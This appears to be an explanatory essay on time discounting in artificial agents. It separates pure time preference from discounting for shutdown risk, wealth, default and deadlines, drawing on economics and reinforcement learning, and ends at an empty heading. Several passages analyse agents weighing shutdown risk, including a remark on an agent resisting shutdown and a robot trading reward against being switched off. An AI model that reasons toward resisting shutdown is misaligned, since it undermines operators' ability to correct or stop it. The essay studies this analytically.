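# Pure time preference versus impure discounting in artificial agents

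## Reasons to prefer a reward sooner

Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Economists use the idea to explain why people save or borrow, and governments use it to compare what a project costs today with what it will yield decades from now. It also applies to artificial agents, software systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals, because they can face a choice between a small gain now and a larger one later. People know they may die before a later gain arrives, and an artificial agent faces a similar risk because its operators can shut it down or replace it with a newer system. An agent that prefers sooner rewards because it expects to be shut down or replaced may behave for a long time exactly like one that cares less about later times. The difference starts to matter when someone threatens the agent with shutdown or promises it a reward for waiting.

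Suppose an agent can now have 1 unit of something it values, or wait one step and have 1.1 units. A step is the interval between one decision and the next, such as a day or a round of a game. If the agent takes the 1 unit, at least six explanations fit its choice.

### Six explanations of one choice

Perhaps the agent cares less about the next step simply because it comes later, which is pure time preference. It is sure that it will still be running and that the reward will come, and the reward would do it just as much good then as now. If it gives the next step less than 1/1.1 (about 91 per cent) of the weight it gives the present, it takes 1 unit now over 1.1 units at the next step. The other five explanations don't require the agent to care less about a benefit just because it comes later.

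The agent may expect to be richer by the time a later reward arrives. An extra unit usually does less good to someone who already has plenty. If the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to the agent's holdings, and the agent expects to hold 12 per cent more at the next step, then 1.1 units at that step will do it only about 98 per cent as much good as 1 unit does now.

The agent may also prefer the early unit because it can invest it. At a return of 12 per cent per step, 1 unit now becomes 1.12 units at the next step, more than the 1.1 units it would get by waiting. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of research on people, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) describe someone who prefers $100 now to $200 in ten years because she believes she can invest the $100 and end up with more than $200. She may care about the tenth year as much as about today.

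An agent may also prefer a reward sooner because it could be shut down before a later one arrives. If it thinks the probability of shutdown before the next step is above one in eleven, the 1.1 units are worth less in expectation than 1 unit now. This holds only if the reward is worthless to the agent after shutdown, which is true of some goals but not others. The Scottish economist John Rae, who made choice over time a subject of its own in 1834, described a similar pattern in people. He wrote that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals", while men in safe work and healthy countries were frugal.

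An agent may also prefer a reward sooner because the payer may default. The arithmetic is the same as for shutdown, with the same threshold of 9.1 per cent, but having a trustworthy third party hold the money removes only the risk of default, not the risk of shutdown. Doubts about payment are hard to keep out of experiments. Frederick and colleagues criticise a 1989 study in which Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil asked people to imagine that a "financially solid" public institute owed them money but was temporarily short of funds. The respondents named the later sum that would be as good as immediate payment, and their answers implied discount rates between 9 and 60 per cent a year. They had reason to doubt an institute that could not pay today, and they had also lived through three-digit inflation. Frederick and colleagues conclude that there might be no pure time preference left after allowing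 for all such influences.

The last explanation is a deadline. An agent that needs 1 unit to finish a job today gets nothing from 1.1 units tomorrow, even if it is certain that it will survive and that the payer is honest.

The psychologists Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered one group of people 100 Dutch florins immediately or 110 florins in a month, and 82 per cent took the 100. They offered another group a 50 per cent chance of 100 florins immediately or a 50 per cent chance of 110 in a month, and only 39 per cent chose the sooner option. Halving both probabilities doesn't change the ratio between the expected sums, so someone who preferred the sooner sum only because they gave next month a fixed lower weight should choose the same way in both versions. Much of the first group's apparent impatience was therefore probably a preference for certainty.

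Frederick and colleagues distinguish "time discounting", which covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, from "time preference", which covers only the preference for having utility sooner. Utility here means how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Only the first of the six explanations is a time preference in this sense.

### Factors, rates and survival

A discount factor is the weight on one unit at some later time, relative to one unit now. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, defines it as the most that one should give up today to gain one unit at time t. A discount rate is the speed at which that weight falls, as a proportion of the weight. If R(t) is the discount factor, the rate is r = −(1/R)(dR/dt), and a constant rate gives R(t) = exp(−rt). A benefit a century away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight at a constant rate of 1 per cent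 a year, and about 5 per cent at 3 per cent a year.

An agent that might stop running has a survival probability s, which is the chance it assigns to continuing to run through each step. Its shutdown probability is p = 1 − s. The hazard rate λ is the same risk in continuous time: the chance of stopping per unit of time, given that the agent is still running. If the hazard rate is constant, the survival probability over one unit of time is exp(−λ).

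Now let β, the pure factor, be the weight that the agent gives to one unit of utility one step later when that unit is certain. An agent with β = 1 has no pure time preference. With probability s the agent is there to enjoy the unit, which it values at β, and with probability p it is gone and gets nothing. The expected value of the unit is therefore s × β + p × 0, which gives

γ = β × s

where γ is the observed discount factor, the weight per step that the agent's choices reveal. After t steps the weight is γ to the power t. The formula covers the simplest case, in which β and s stay constant, payers are reliable, no deadline looms, and the agent cannot invest and does not expect to grow richer.

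| | Per step | In continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | pure factor β | pure rate ρ, with β = exp(−ρ) |
| Survival | survival probability s = 1 − p | hazard rate λ, with s = exp(−λ) |
| Both together | observed factor γ = β × s | weight at delay t is exp(−(ρ + λ)t) |

An agent with β = 0.9 that is certain to survive and an agent with β = 1 that sees a 10 per cent chance of shutdown at every step both have γ = 0.9. Both value the 1.1 units at 0.99, so they take the 1 unit instead. An agent with β and s both at about 0.949 does the same. The three agents' weights also match at longer delays, because each further step cuts them by the same 10 per cent, a pattern called exponential discounting.

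### Discounting utility and discounting goods

The "units" so far could be units of utility or of something that produces utility, such as money, and the difference matters a good deal. Shane Frederick's dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* (2000), centers on the distinction between giving a future consequence less weight because it will yield less utility and giving less weight to future utility itself.

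Economists separate the two with the Ramsey equation, which bears the name of Frank Ramsey, author of a 1928 paper on how much a society should save:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption (goods and services), δ is the discount rate on utility, and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term η measures how quickly the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. If η is 1, a 1 per cent rise in consumption lowers that value by 1 per cent.

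The equation follows from the value of one extra unit of goods at time t, which is the weight on utility at t multiplied by the utility the unit adds. The weight shrinks at the rate δ. The added utility shrinks at the rate ηg, because people who consume more gain less from each additional unit. When two quantities shrink at steady proportional rates, their product shrinks at the sum of those rates, so the value of the extra unit shrinks at the rate δ + ηg.

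The best-known figures come from the Stern Review, the study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. It set δ at 0.1 per cent a year and η at 1, and took consumption to grow by 1.3 per cent a year:

r = 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%

On these figures, a unit of consumption a century from now has about 25 per cent of the weight it would have today, and a unit of utility has about 90 per cent. Nearly all of the discounting therefore reflects the expectation that people will be richer, rather than less concern for their well-being. The economist William Nordhaus used a total rate of 5 per cent, which leaves consumption with less than 1 per cent of its weight after a century. Greaves attributes the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus over how much climate action is worth its cost almost entirely to this difference in total rates.

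The same correction applies to individuals. Gretchen Chapman measured how much people valued different sums and used this to recalculate their discount rates in utility. Frederick and colleagues, who knew of no other study that had tried this, report that these rates were substantially lower than the rates in dollars. A test that pays an artificial agent in money likewise measures the discount rate on money (r), which equals the rate of pure time preference (δ) only if each extra unit is worth as much to the agent as the last one (η = 0) or the agent expects no growth in what it has (g = 0).

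### How pure is the "pure rate"?

In the Stern Review, δ is above zero only because there may be no future people. Stern held that the well-being of future people matters as much as ours, so his δ does not measure how much less he cares about later utility because it is later, even though economists commonly call δ the "pure rate of time preference". Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that the sole component of his δ is an assumed 0.1 per cent yearly risk of human extinction. In the notation above, Stern's ρ is zero and his λ is 0.1 per cent a year, which implies a roughly 9.5 per cent chance of extinction over a century.

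The economist Partha Dasgupta (2006), commenting on the Review, more candidly called δ the "time/risk discount rate". Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, argues that Stern's reasoning extends beyond extinction to every outside event that stops an action from having its intended result, and so supports a higher δ than the risk of extinction alone. Before climate economics, Paul Samuelson's 1937 model, still the standard one, had already combined all the psychological motives for preferring a reward sooner into a single discount rate. Those motives included the uncertainty of life that Rae had seen in sailors and soldiers.

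Some philosophers would keep the risk of extinction out of the discount rate. Derek Parfit wanted to count it directly among the expected costs and benefits of an action. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that at one level this is a dispute about terms, since both methods give the same answer. They are right as long as the risk stays fixed, and they themselves allow only background risk in the rate. If an action makes extinction more likely, the lost future counts as a cost of that action. The same restriction applies to artificial agents. An agent choosing between two rewards can take its shutdown probability as given and fold it into γ, but an agent deciding whether to resist shutdown cannot, because its choice changes that probability.

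The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public projects, uses separate symbols for pure time preference and risk. Its discount rate is r = δ + L + μg, where δ is pure time preference, L is catastrophic and systemic risk, and μ corresponds to η (Oxera, *A formula for success*, 2020). The rate is 3.5 per cent for projects of up to 30 years. Giving risk its own term does not settle how large that term should be. When the Treasury commissioned a new review, it asked whether L still accounts for those risks correctly. Freeman and Groom (2026) discuss δ and L in different chapters of *Green Book Discount Rate Review*.

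"Impure discounting" also has a competing meaning. Mintz-Woo introduced the phrase for discounting applied to money rather than utility. In that sense, Stern's allowance for the risk of extinction is pure discounting, because it applies to utility.

Here, pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later, with its size and probability held fixed. Impure discounting means giving it less weight for any other reason, such as growing wealth, a payer who may default, or the chance that the agent will not be there to receive it. Under these definitions, Stern's δ is entirely impure, and "pure rate" refers only to ρ.

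Philosophers and economists disagree about whether pure time preference is ever reasonable, but an artificial agent might have one either way. On one view, an agent's discounting is a basic preference, like anything else the agent wants. On another, it reflects the agent's estimate of its own survival, so the agent discounts the future more steeply the more likely it thinks it is to be shut down. Discounting may also come from training. Developers often include a discount factor in an agent's training objective, and the agent may go on choosing accordingly whatever it believes about its survival.

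## Impatience as a preference in its own right

An agent whose discounting is a basic preference wants rewards sooner even when it expects no shutdown and trusts whoever provides them. Economists described people this way before they had a formula for discounting. In the 1880s the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk wrote about a "preference for advancing the timing of future satisfactions", as *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) calls it.

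Most economists of the period treated this preference as a flaw of character and blamed it for low saving and poverty, as Callender recounts in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*. The American economist Irving Fisher mostly agreed, but he thought that poverty could also cause impatience, by exaggerating "the needs of the present", and that this made impatience "partly rational". If money really does a poor person more good this week than it will next year, the impatience that Fisher excused is impure, because the later benefit is smaller. Arthur Pigou blamed a "faulty telescopic faculty", which makes later pleasures look smaller than they will be. That isn't pure time preference either, because someone who underrates a later pleasure has made a bad forecast and might give the pleasure its full weight if she saw its true size.

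W. S. Jevons separated risk from time preference in 1871. He held that people get the most out of a good when v × p × q is the same in every period, where v is the utility of one more unit, p is the probability of getting it, and q is the weight on future utility relative to present utility. In the notation used for agents, q is the pure factor β, and p corresponds to the survival probability s.

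Suppose someone has two pieces of cake, and the first piece eaten on any day gives her 10 units of utility and the second gives her 6. Let p be the probability, in her view, that a saved piece will still be there tomorrow, and q the weight she gives tomorrow's utility relative to today's. Saving a piece is worth 10 × p × q, so she eats both today if p × q is below 0.6. She does so either if she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the cake will be gone (p = 0.5, q = 1) or if she is sure of the cake but cares half as much about tomorrow (p = 1, q = 0.5). Jevons thought that a person of perfect good sense would allow for p but set q to 1, because "time should have no influence".

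### Samuelson's formula and Koopmans's theorem

Samuelson's 1937 model, which rolled all such motives into one rate, values a stream of utilities u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on as

u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …

with the same factor γ at every step. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that discounting was a side effect of another project. Samuelson wanted to measure how much utility people get from income. Ordinary purchases can't reveal this, because they show which of two baskets a person prefers but not by how much. He therefore imagined someone spreading her income over time. Given the interest rate and her discount rate, her spending plan shows how quickly an extra dollar loses value to her as her income rises. Samuelson offered no argument that a rational person would discount at a constant rate, and he denied that his model had any bearing on ethical judgments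 of policy.

Koopmans supplied a foundation. He considered programs, which are endless sequences of consumption with one entry for each period, and imposed five conditions on how an agent values them:

1. Continuity: a slight change to a program changes its value only slightly.
2. Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can make a program better or worse.
3. No complementarity: the ranking of options for the first period doesn't depend on what comes later, and the ranking of options for later periods doesn't depend on the first.
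4. Stationarity: if two programs begin with the same consumption, the agent ranks them the same way after dropping that first period and moving everything else one period earlier.
5. Boundedness: there is a best program and a worst one.

Stationarity is the most debated of Koopmans's axioms. In an example from the HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must, under stationarity, also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days.

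Koopmans proved that his five conditions, which don't include impatience, imply it for broad classes of programs. Samuelson's formula requires a stronger independence condition, under which trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on what happens afterwards. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) repaired technical gaps in Koopmans's analysis and gave an exact version of the result. Its conditions include one under which a sufficiently remote future makes little difference to any preference. An agent that meets them all ranks programs by discounted utility, with a unique discount factor between 0 and 1.

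The discount factor γ is set below 1 because the horizon is infinite. If γ were 1, one unit of utility per period forever and two units per period forever would both add up to infinity, so their sums could not be used to rank them. Any permanent gain, however small, would also justify any loss in the first period. At γ = 0.99, giving up 1 unit now is worthwhile only if it brings more than about 0.0101 units in every later period. An agent that expects to run for exactly ten steps doesn't need a factor below 1, since it can add up ten utilities at full weight.

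The theorem also doesn't show whether the factor measures a taste for the present or a belief about survival. *Once Upon a Time Preference* (Traeger, 2012) points out that Koopmans assumed a certain world, so for an agent that takes its programs as certain, γ equals β. But an agent with β = 1 meets the same conditions if it sees a 10 per cent chance of shutdown before every step and cares about nothing that happens after it stops. Its ranking is stationary because, if it survives one step, it faces the same risk from then on as it did before. The theorem assigns this agent a factor of 0.9, which comes entirely from its belief about survival. Menahem Yaari built beliefs of this kind into economic theory in 1965.

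Choices between single rewards establish even less than choices between whole programs. Fievet notes that in modern theory, many pairs of a utility function and a discount rate can represent the same preferences over time. For example, a discount factor of 0.9 with a positive utility function u ranks single dated rewards exactly as a factor of 0.81 with u² does. Koopmans's theorem avoids this ambiguity because it covers streams of consumption, in which utilities from several periods have to be added.

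### Must a rational agent be neutral about time?

Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls held that a rational person cares equally about every part of her life, a position called temporal neutrality. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* explains that neutralists still accept giving a near benefit more weight because it is more likely to arrive, or because the person may die before a later one. They regard these as reasons about risk, not time. In the notation above, a neutralist sets β at 1 and lets γ fall as low as the chance of survival warrants. Frank Ramsey's equation contains a term for discounting utility, but he considered the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination.

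The argument for neutrality starts from the premise that a preference between two things should rest on some difference that makes one of them better. An hour of toothache hurts as much on Thursday as on Tuesday. If only the date differs, neutralists see no reason for the later pain to matter less.

Followers of David Hume reply that reasoning can correct an agent's factual mistakes and expose conflicts among its preferences, but cannot establish what it should want. If an agent with β = 0.9 knows exactly how good a later reward will be and how likely it is to arrive, it has made no mistake for reasoning to correct. Economists in Samuelson's time took a similar view, which Callender sums up as "preferences are preferences". HET Website objects that this doesn't explain why impatience is so general when tastes in toothpaste vary immensely between people. That is a fair objection if the view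 is meant to explain human behaviour, but a preference can need explaining without being irrational.

The central disagreement between neutralists and Humeans is whether a preference about timing needs a justification that a preference about flavour does not. Neutralists have to explain why it does. Arguing that dates are arbitrary will not persuade Humeans, who think basic preferences are allowed to be arbitrary. For choices within an agent's own life, the Humean position seems harder to argue against.

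Even a Humean can criticise an agent for inconsistency, and economists have used this criticism against many forms of impatience. Callender gives the example of someone who halves the value of a reward that is a week away but makes no further cut for longer delays. She takes $100 now over $110 in a week, because the later sum counts as only $55. If she is asked today to choose between $100 in one week and $110 in two, she compares $50 with $55 and chooses to wait for the $110. If she still discounts in the same way a week later, she will switch to the $100. Someone who halves the value again for every extra week compares $50 with $27.50, so she chooses the $100 both today and a week later.

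The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that only exponential discounting guarantees that an agent will follow through on its plans. Others may be able to exploit an agent that keeps reversing its choices. But Strotz's result restricts the shape of discounting, not its level. A constant discount factor β of 0.5 satisfies it as well as 0.99 or 1, so an agent can be extremely impatient and still perfectly consistent. This is probably the best argument that a rational agent can have a pure time preference.

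Callender rejects even the restriction on the discount function's shape, arguing that non-exponential discounting is often rational. The standard model assumes a single constant rate for every kind of outcome, but he observes that nobody expects a constant conversion factor per pound for goods arranged by weight. He suggests that we understand discounting over time much as we understand discounting over distance, without expecting one formula.

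The argument from exploitation also has a gap. Stationarity concerns two preferences that an agent holds at the same moment, while a reversal is a change in preference from one moment to another. The woman who plans to wait for the $110 loses nothing if she keeps to her plan. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* identifies the missing assumption as "invariance", which means that next week she must feel about "now or a week later" exactly as she does today. When Yoram Halevy and others tested invariance, a substantial number of people violated it. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* describes someone who likes an occasional glass of wine. She wants one today because she had none yesterday, but wants none on day 10 because she will have had one on day 9. Her preferences violate stationarity, although she and her future self agree about both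 days.

These objections do more to weaken the case for exponential discounting than to support pure time preference. Callender wants researchers to ask which conditions make non-exponential discounting rational. If those conditions are hardship or uncertainty about later rewards, the discounting they justify is impure.

Traeger argues that the requirements of rationality together rule out pure time preference. His agents may dislike risk for its own sake, beyond any wish to keep consumption steady. He requires them to rank gambles the same way now and later, and to refuse to pay for early information they can't use. Suppose such an agent prefers 1 unit of utility for certain to an even chance of 3 units or nothing. If the discount factor β is 0.5 and the choice is two steps away, the stakes shrink to 0.25 and 0.75. An agent that minds large risks more than small ones may now favour the gamble,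 then turn it down when the time comes. Setting β to 1 removes the conflict, because delay no longer shrinks the stakes.

The result depends on that extra dislike of risk, because an agent that simply maximises expected discounted utility meets all of Traeger's requirements with β below 1. Traeger regards the extra dislike as normal and cites evidence that people have it, but an artificial agent need not have it.

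### Caring less about a future self

Some philosophers defend impatience by questioning whether the person who receives a later benefit is fully the same person as the one choosing now. The dissertation *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* outlines their argument. If no single entity lasts through a whole life, the stages of one life may be as separate as different people, and discounting one's own later utility would resemble discounting someone else's. In Derek Parfit's well-known version of this view, what matters is connectedness, or how much a later self shares one's present memories, intentions and character. A person may care less about herself at 80 than about herself next year because she expects to have less in common with her 80-year-old self.

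*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) cites psychological evidence that the average person's mental picture of her future self is often closer to her picture of another person than to her picture of herself now. This may help to explain impatience, but it doesn't justify it, because another person's pain still gives us a reason to prevent it. If my future self is like another person, leaving her with a painful illness so that I can enjoy myself today looks less like imprudence and more like harming someone else.

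Even if the argument from identity succeeds, it does not support pure time preference. Suppose Anna will have brain surgery next week that will erase most of her memories and alter her character, while Ben expects to be much the same in twenty years. The argument implies that Anna should discount next week heavily and Ben should hardly discount the next two decades. Their concern depends on how connected they are to their future selves, and for most people this connectedness happens to fall over time. Both could have no pure time preference (β = 1). Discounting for reduced connectedness is impure because it is caused by something other than delay. There is also no reason to expect it to be exponential, because people may change slowly for years and then abruptly.

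### Other people's futures

In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves separates a private discount factor, which reflects one person's preferences, from the social factor that a benevolent planner would use for public policy. The Humean defence is much weaker for the social factor, since my taste for the present is a poor reason to impose burdens on people who don't share it. The argument from personal identity doesn't carry over well either, because most people alive today are other people to me, just as future generations are.

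The usual argument for neutrality in social policy appeals to impartiality. The political theorist Simon Caney argues that a person's location in time is as arbitrary a ground for discrimination as race or gender. According to Toby Ord, nearly all philosophers reject pure time preference in social policy.

Lloyd is one of the few who defend pure time preference. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker with two missile launchers who can disable only one. One missile will kill 5,000 people in a town in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in a very similar town in seventy years. Many people he discussed the case with thought she should save the 5,000. A pure rate of about 0.26 per cent a year is enough to produce that answer. Weak imagination is a less convincing explanation here than in private choices, because it is not obvious that 5,000 strangers today are easier to picture than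 6,000 similar strangers later.

Lloyd holds that nearness in time itself always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. He compares it with the ties to family, friends and compatriots that many philosophers believe create special obligations. Because his claim is about duties, he can accept that a death in a century is as bad as a death next year and still hold that the duty to prevent the later one is weaker. Other defences of social discounting use time as a stand-in for something else. Andreas Mogensen, for example, appeals to our closer kinship with earlier descendants, which makes the resulting discounting impure.

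Lloyd also thinks discounting is plausible only if the weight on distant people levels off above zero, which rules out exponential discounting. At a constant discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one life now would outweigh 20,000 lives in a thousand years.

Survey evidence for such views is mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64 per cent of respondents called a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years "equally bad". But when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to match one that saves 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. Frederick suspected that the wording of this question suggested the expected answer, and that respondents doubted whether the later lives would be saved, which would make some of their discounting impure.

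Private and social impatience may not even be positively correlated. Lloyd reports a study by Jacobs and Matthews in which people who were more impatient in their own affairs discounted less in matters of public policy. Another study, by Bechtel and colleagues, found no correlation between private impatience and support for four future-oriented policies. How an artificial agent trades off its own rewards might therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give a government.

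### Impatience with survival guaranteed

An artificial agent can be consistent and still have a pure discount factor below 1, and an engineer could give it one by writing the factor into its goals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes maximising expected discounted return as the standard aim in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. However, a trained system need not adopt that discounting as its own.

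Suppose an agent has a pure discount factor of β = 0.9 and sees a 5 per cent chance of shutdown at each step. Its observed discount factor is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so it values 1.1 units at the next step at about 0.94 and takes 1 unit now instead. If its operators then convince it that it will certainly keep running, the observed factor rises to 0.9 and the agent values the later reward at 0.99. It still takes 1 unit now, and would wait only for more than about 1.11 units.

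An agent with β = 1 and a survival probability of 0.855 makes the same choices before the guarantee. Once it believes the guarantee, it will wait for anything above 1 unit.

An agent may remain impatient when its survival is guaranteed without having a pure time preference. It might expect retraining to change its goals and care less about its later self as a result, or it might doubt that the reward will arrive. Its operators would have to rule out these reasons too before attributing the remaining discount to β.

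## Discounting as an estimate of survival

An agent that cares equally about every moment will still discount the future if it may not be running when a later reward arrives. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2011) notes that Irving Fisher gave this reason for human impatience, since we may die before we can enjoy a reward. *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) turned the idea into a model that economists still use. If risk can produce every pattern of impatience that we observe, we may not need to assume a pure time preference.

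Yaari adds up the utilities of all the periods in a life and then averages over the possible lengths of that life. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility at every step. It thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of running for one step, a 30 per cent chance of running for two and a 50 per cent chance of running for three. Those runs are worth 10, 20 and 30 units, so their probability-weighted average is 23. Multiplying the utility of each step by the probability of reaching it gives the same total. The agent believes it is certain to reach the first step, 80 per cent likely to reach the second and 50 per cent likely to reach the third, and 10 + 8 + 5 = 23. The survival probabilities act as discount factors, although the agent values all three steps equally.

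In continuous time, let S(t) be the probability of still being alive at time t, D(t) the weight that pure time preference gives to that time, and u(t) the utility enjoyed then. Expected lifetime utility is

∫ S(t) × D(t) × u(t) dt

Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, points out that the discount rate at any age is then the death rate λ plus the rate of pure time preference ρ. In *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, ρ is zero, so people discount later enjoyment only by the probability of living to have it.

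People's chance of dying is too small to explain much of their discounting. Bommier puts the yearly death rate in a country such as the United States at about 0.2 per cent at age 40 and below 1 per cent until age 60, while experiments often find discount rates many times higher. Discount rates also don't always fall as people's chances of survival improve. *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability*, a study of South Africans, found high rates among those who thought their survival least likely, as Yaari's model would predict, but also among those who thought it most likely. An artificial agent may face a much higher risk of being shut down than a person does of dying. If its operators shut down such systems at random, after an average of one year, its hazard rate is 1 per year, and a reward a year away keeps only 37 per cent of its weight.

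### A constant hazard

Exponential discounting follows when the hazard rate stays the same. Among agents that have lasted until time t, a fraction λdt will stop during the next short interval dt, so S(t) falls by λS(t)dt. The only function that starts at 1 and shrinks in this way is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that the exponential survival curve is the only memoryless one. An agent that has already run for a thousand steps has the same chance of lasting ten more as an agent that has just started, so having survived that long gives it no reason to revise its plans.

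Reinforcement learning has an exact version of this result for separate steps, which Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, take from a textbook by Martin Puterman. Suppose that after every step an agent stops with probability 1 − γ, whatever it has done, and earns nothing afterwards. It is sure of its first reward, r₀. It gets the second only if it survives once, which has probability γ, and the third only if it survives twice, which has probability γ². Its expected total reward is

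r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If an agent continues after each step with probability γ, its expected total reward equals the discounted sum that Samuelson proposed, with γ as the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 unit per step has a discounted value of 10. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each step runs for 10 steps on average, so it also collects 10 units on average. An engineer who wants an impatient agent can therefore write the same objective as one who is allowing for the risk that somebody switches off a robot.

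The equivalence fails if the agent's behaviour affects its chance of being stopped. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 unit of reward per step by driving carefully, with a 2 per cent chance at each step that its operators shut it down. Driving fast earns 1.5 units per step, with a 10 per cent chance of shutdown. The robot's expected total is 50 units if it always drives carefully and 15 if it always drives fast. But with a fixed discount factor it will drive fast whatever the factor is, because fast driving earns 50 per cent more at every step. To choose well, it needs a separate survival probability for each style of driving.

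Even the agent's current behaviour may not be enough to determine the risk. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a human observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, whose discontent builds up with each unpleasant manoeuvre. If C is the accumulated discontent and θ is the observer's tolerance, the chance that the observer ends the run at a given step is

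1/(1 + exp(θ − C))

With θ = 5, the chance is about 0.7 per cent when C is 0, 12 per cent when C is 3 and 50 per cent when C is 5. One bad manoeuvre therefore raises the risk at every later step until better driving makes up for it. The discount factor is fixed only if nothing the agent does causes discontent. The agent can't see C, so Tennenholtz and colleagues had it use records of when its runs ended or continued to estimate how much each action changes C, and adjust its discount factor to the estimated risk. In a driving game and a set of simple video games, this worked better than alternatives such as a direct penalty for each termination.

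A fixed discount factor also misrepresents a risk that changes on a known schedule. An agent that knows its operators will switch it off immediately after step 100 should give the first 100 steps full weight and later steps none.

### An unknown hazard

An agent rarely knows its hazard rate. Suppose it thinks the chance of shutdown is either 1 per cent or 19 per cent per step, and finds the two equally likely. Its chance of surviving the first step is 90 per cent, the same as if it knew the risk was 10 per cent. Its chance of surviving 20 steps, however, is about 42 per cent, compared with 12 per cent under a known risk of 10 per cent. Nearly all of that 42 per cent comes from the possibility that the risk is low, so an agent that reaches step 20 should be about 98 per cent confident that it faces the lower risk.

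In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou used this kind of reasoning to explain hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at short delays and shallow at long ones. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* illustrates his argument with an animal that stores food a rival may steal and a lender whose debtor may default. A known, constant hazard leads to exponential discounting. If the hazard is uncertain, the animal or lender should average the exponential curves for the possible hazards, weighting each by its probability. For one family of beliefs about the hazard, this average is exactly hyperbolic.

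Those beliefs follow a Gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over positive numbers. Schultheis and colleagues use it for an agent that is sure its hazard rate is constant but doesn't know the value. With shape α and rate b, the density is

f(λ) = b^α × λ^(α−1) × exp(−bλ)/Γ(α)

where Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The average hazard rate is α/b. To find the expected chance of surviving until t, we multiply the density by exp(−λt), the chance of surviving at each hazard rate, and add up over all values of λ. The multiplication turns exp(−bλ) into exp(−(b + t)λ), so the product has the shape of a Gamma density with rate b + t. A true density of that kind would begin with (b + t)^α, whereas this one begins with b^α. Its total is therefore

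S(t) = (b/(b + t))^α

When α is 1, this equals 1/(1 + t/b), which is the standard hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt) with k = 1/b.

If the agent survives until t, Bayes' rule uses the same multiplication to update its beliefs. The agent should multiply its prior density at each hazard rate λ by exp(−λt) and renormalize. Its beliefs then still follow a Gamma distribution, but with rate b + t, so its expected hazard rate falls from α/b to α/(b + t). The figures for α = 1 and b = 10 are as follows.

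| Steps survived | Expected hazard per step | Weight on a reward one step away | Weight on a reward ten steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.667 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.833 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.909 |

At the start, this agent values 1.05 units at the next step at about 0.95, so it takes 1 unit now instead. After 90 steps, it values the same delayed reward at about 1.04, so it waits. It has become more patient, although its tastes and the true hazard have not changed.

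This agent keeps its plans, although hyperbolic discounting is often treated as a cause of plan reversals. At the start, given a choice between 1 unit at step 90 and 1.05 units at step 91, it values them at 0.100 and 0.104 and chooses to wait. If it reaches step 90, it still chooses to wait, because surviving that long has lowered its estimate of the risk. An agent with the same curve as a pure time preference would restart at the steep part of the curve at every step. It too would plan at the start to wait, but at step 90 it would value the 1.05 units at only 0.95 and take the 1 unit instead.

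Schultheis and colleagues also prove that a hyperbolic curve with α at or below 1 gives infinite value to an endless stream of positive rewards. In the example with b = 10, a reward of 1 unit per step is worth about 46 units over the first thousand steps and 115 over the first million, and the total grows without limit. The agent is sure to stop eventually, but it gives enough weight to very low hazard rates that its expected lifetime is infinite. It therefore cannot compare two such endless streams by their totals, a problem economists avoid by setting γ below 1. Setting α to 2 and b to 20 keeps the initial hazard at 0.1 and makes the total finite, at 20 units.

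*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* separates the two assumptions behind Sozou's explanation. The first is that the perceived probability of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay. The second is that a delayed reward is worth its size times that probability, which excludes any aversion to waiting as such and so sets β to 1 in the notation used here. An agent with β below 1 and the same uncertainty about its hazard would give a reward at delay t the weight β^t/(1 + kt). Sozou therefore shows that risk could produce hyperbolic discounting, but not that it does. The explanation fits human lifetimes poorly, since death rates generally rise with age after about 25. It fits stored food and unpaid debts better, and it may fit an artificial agent whose operators haven't told it how often they shut systems down.

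### Learning from one's own survival

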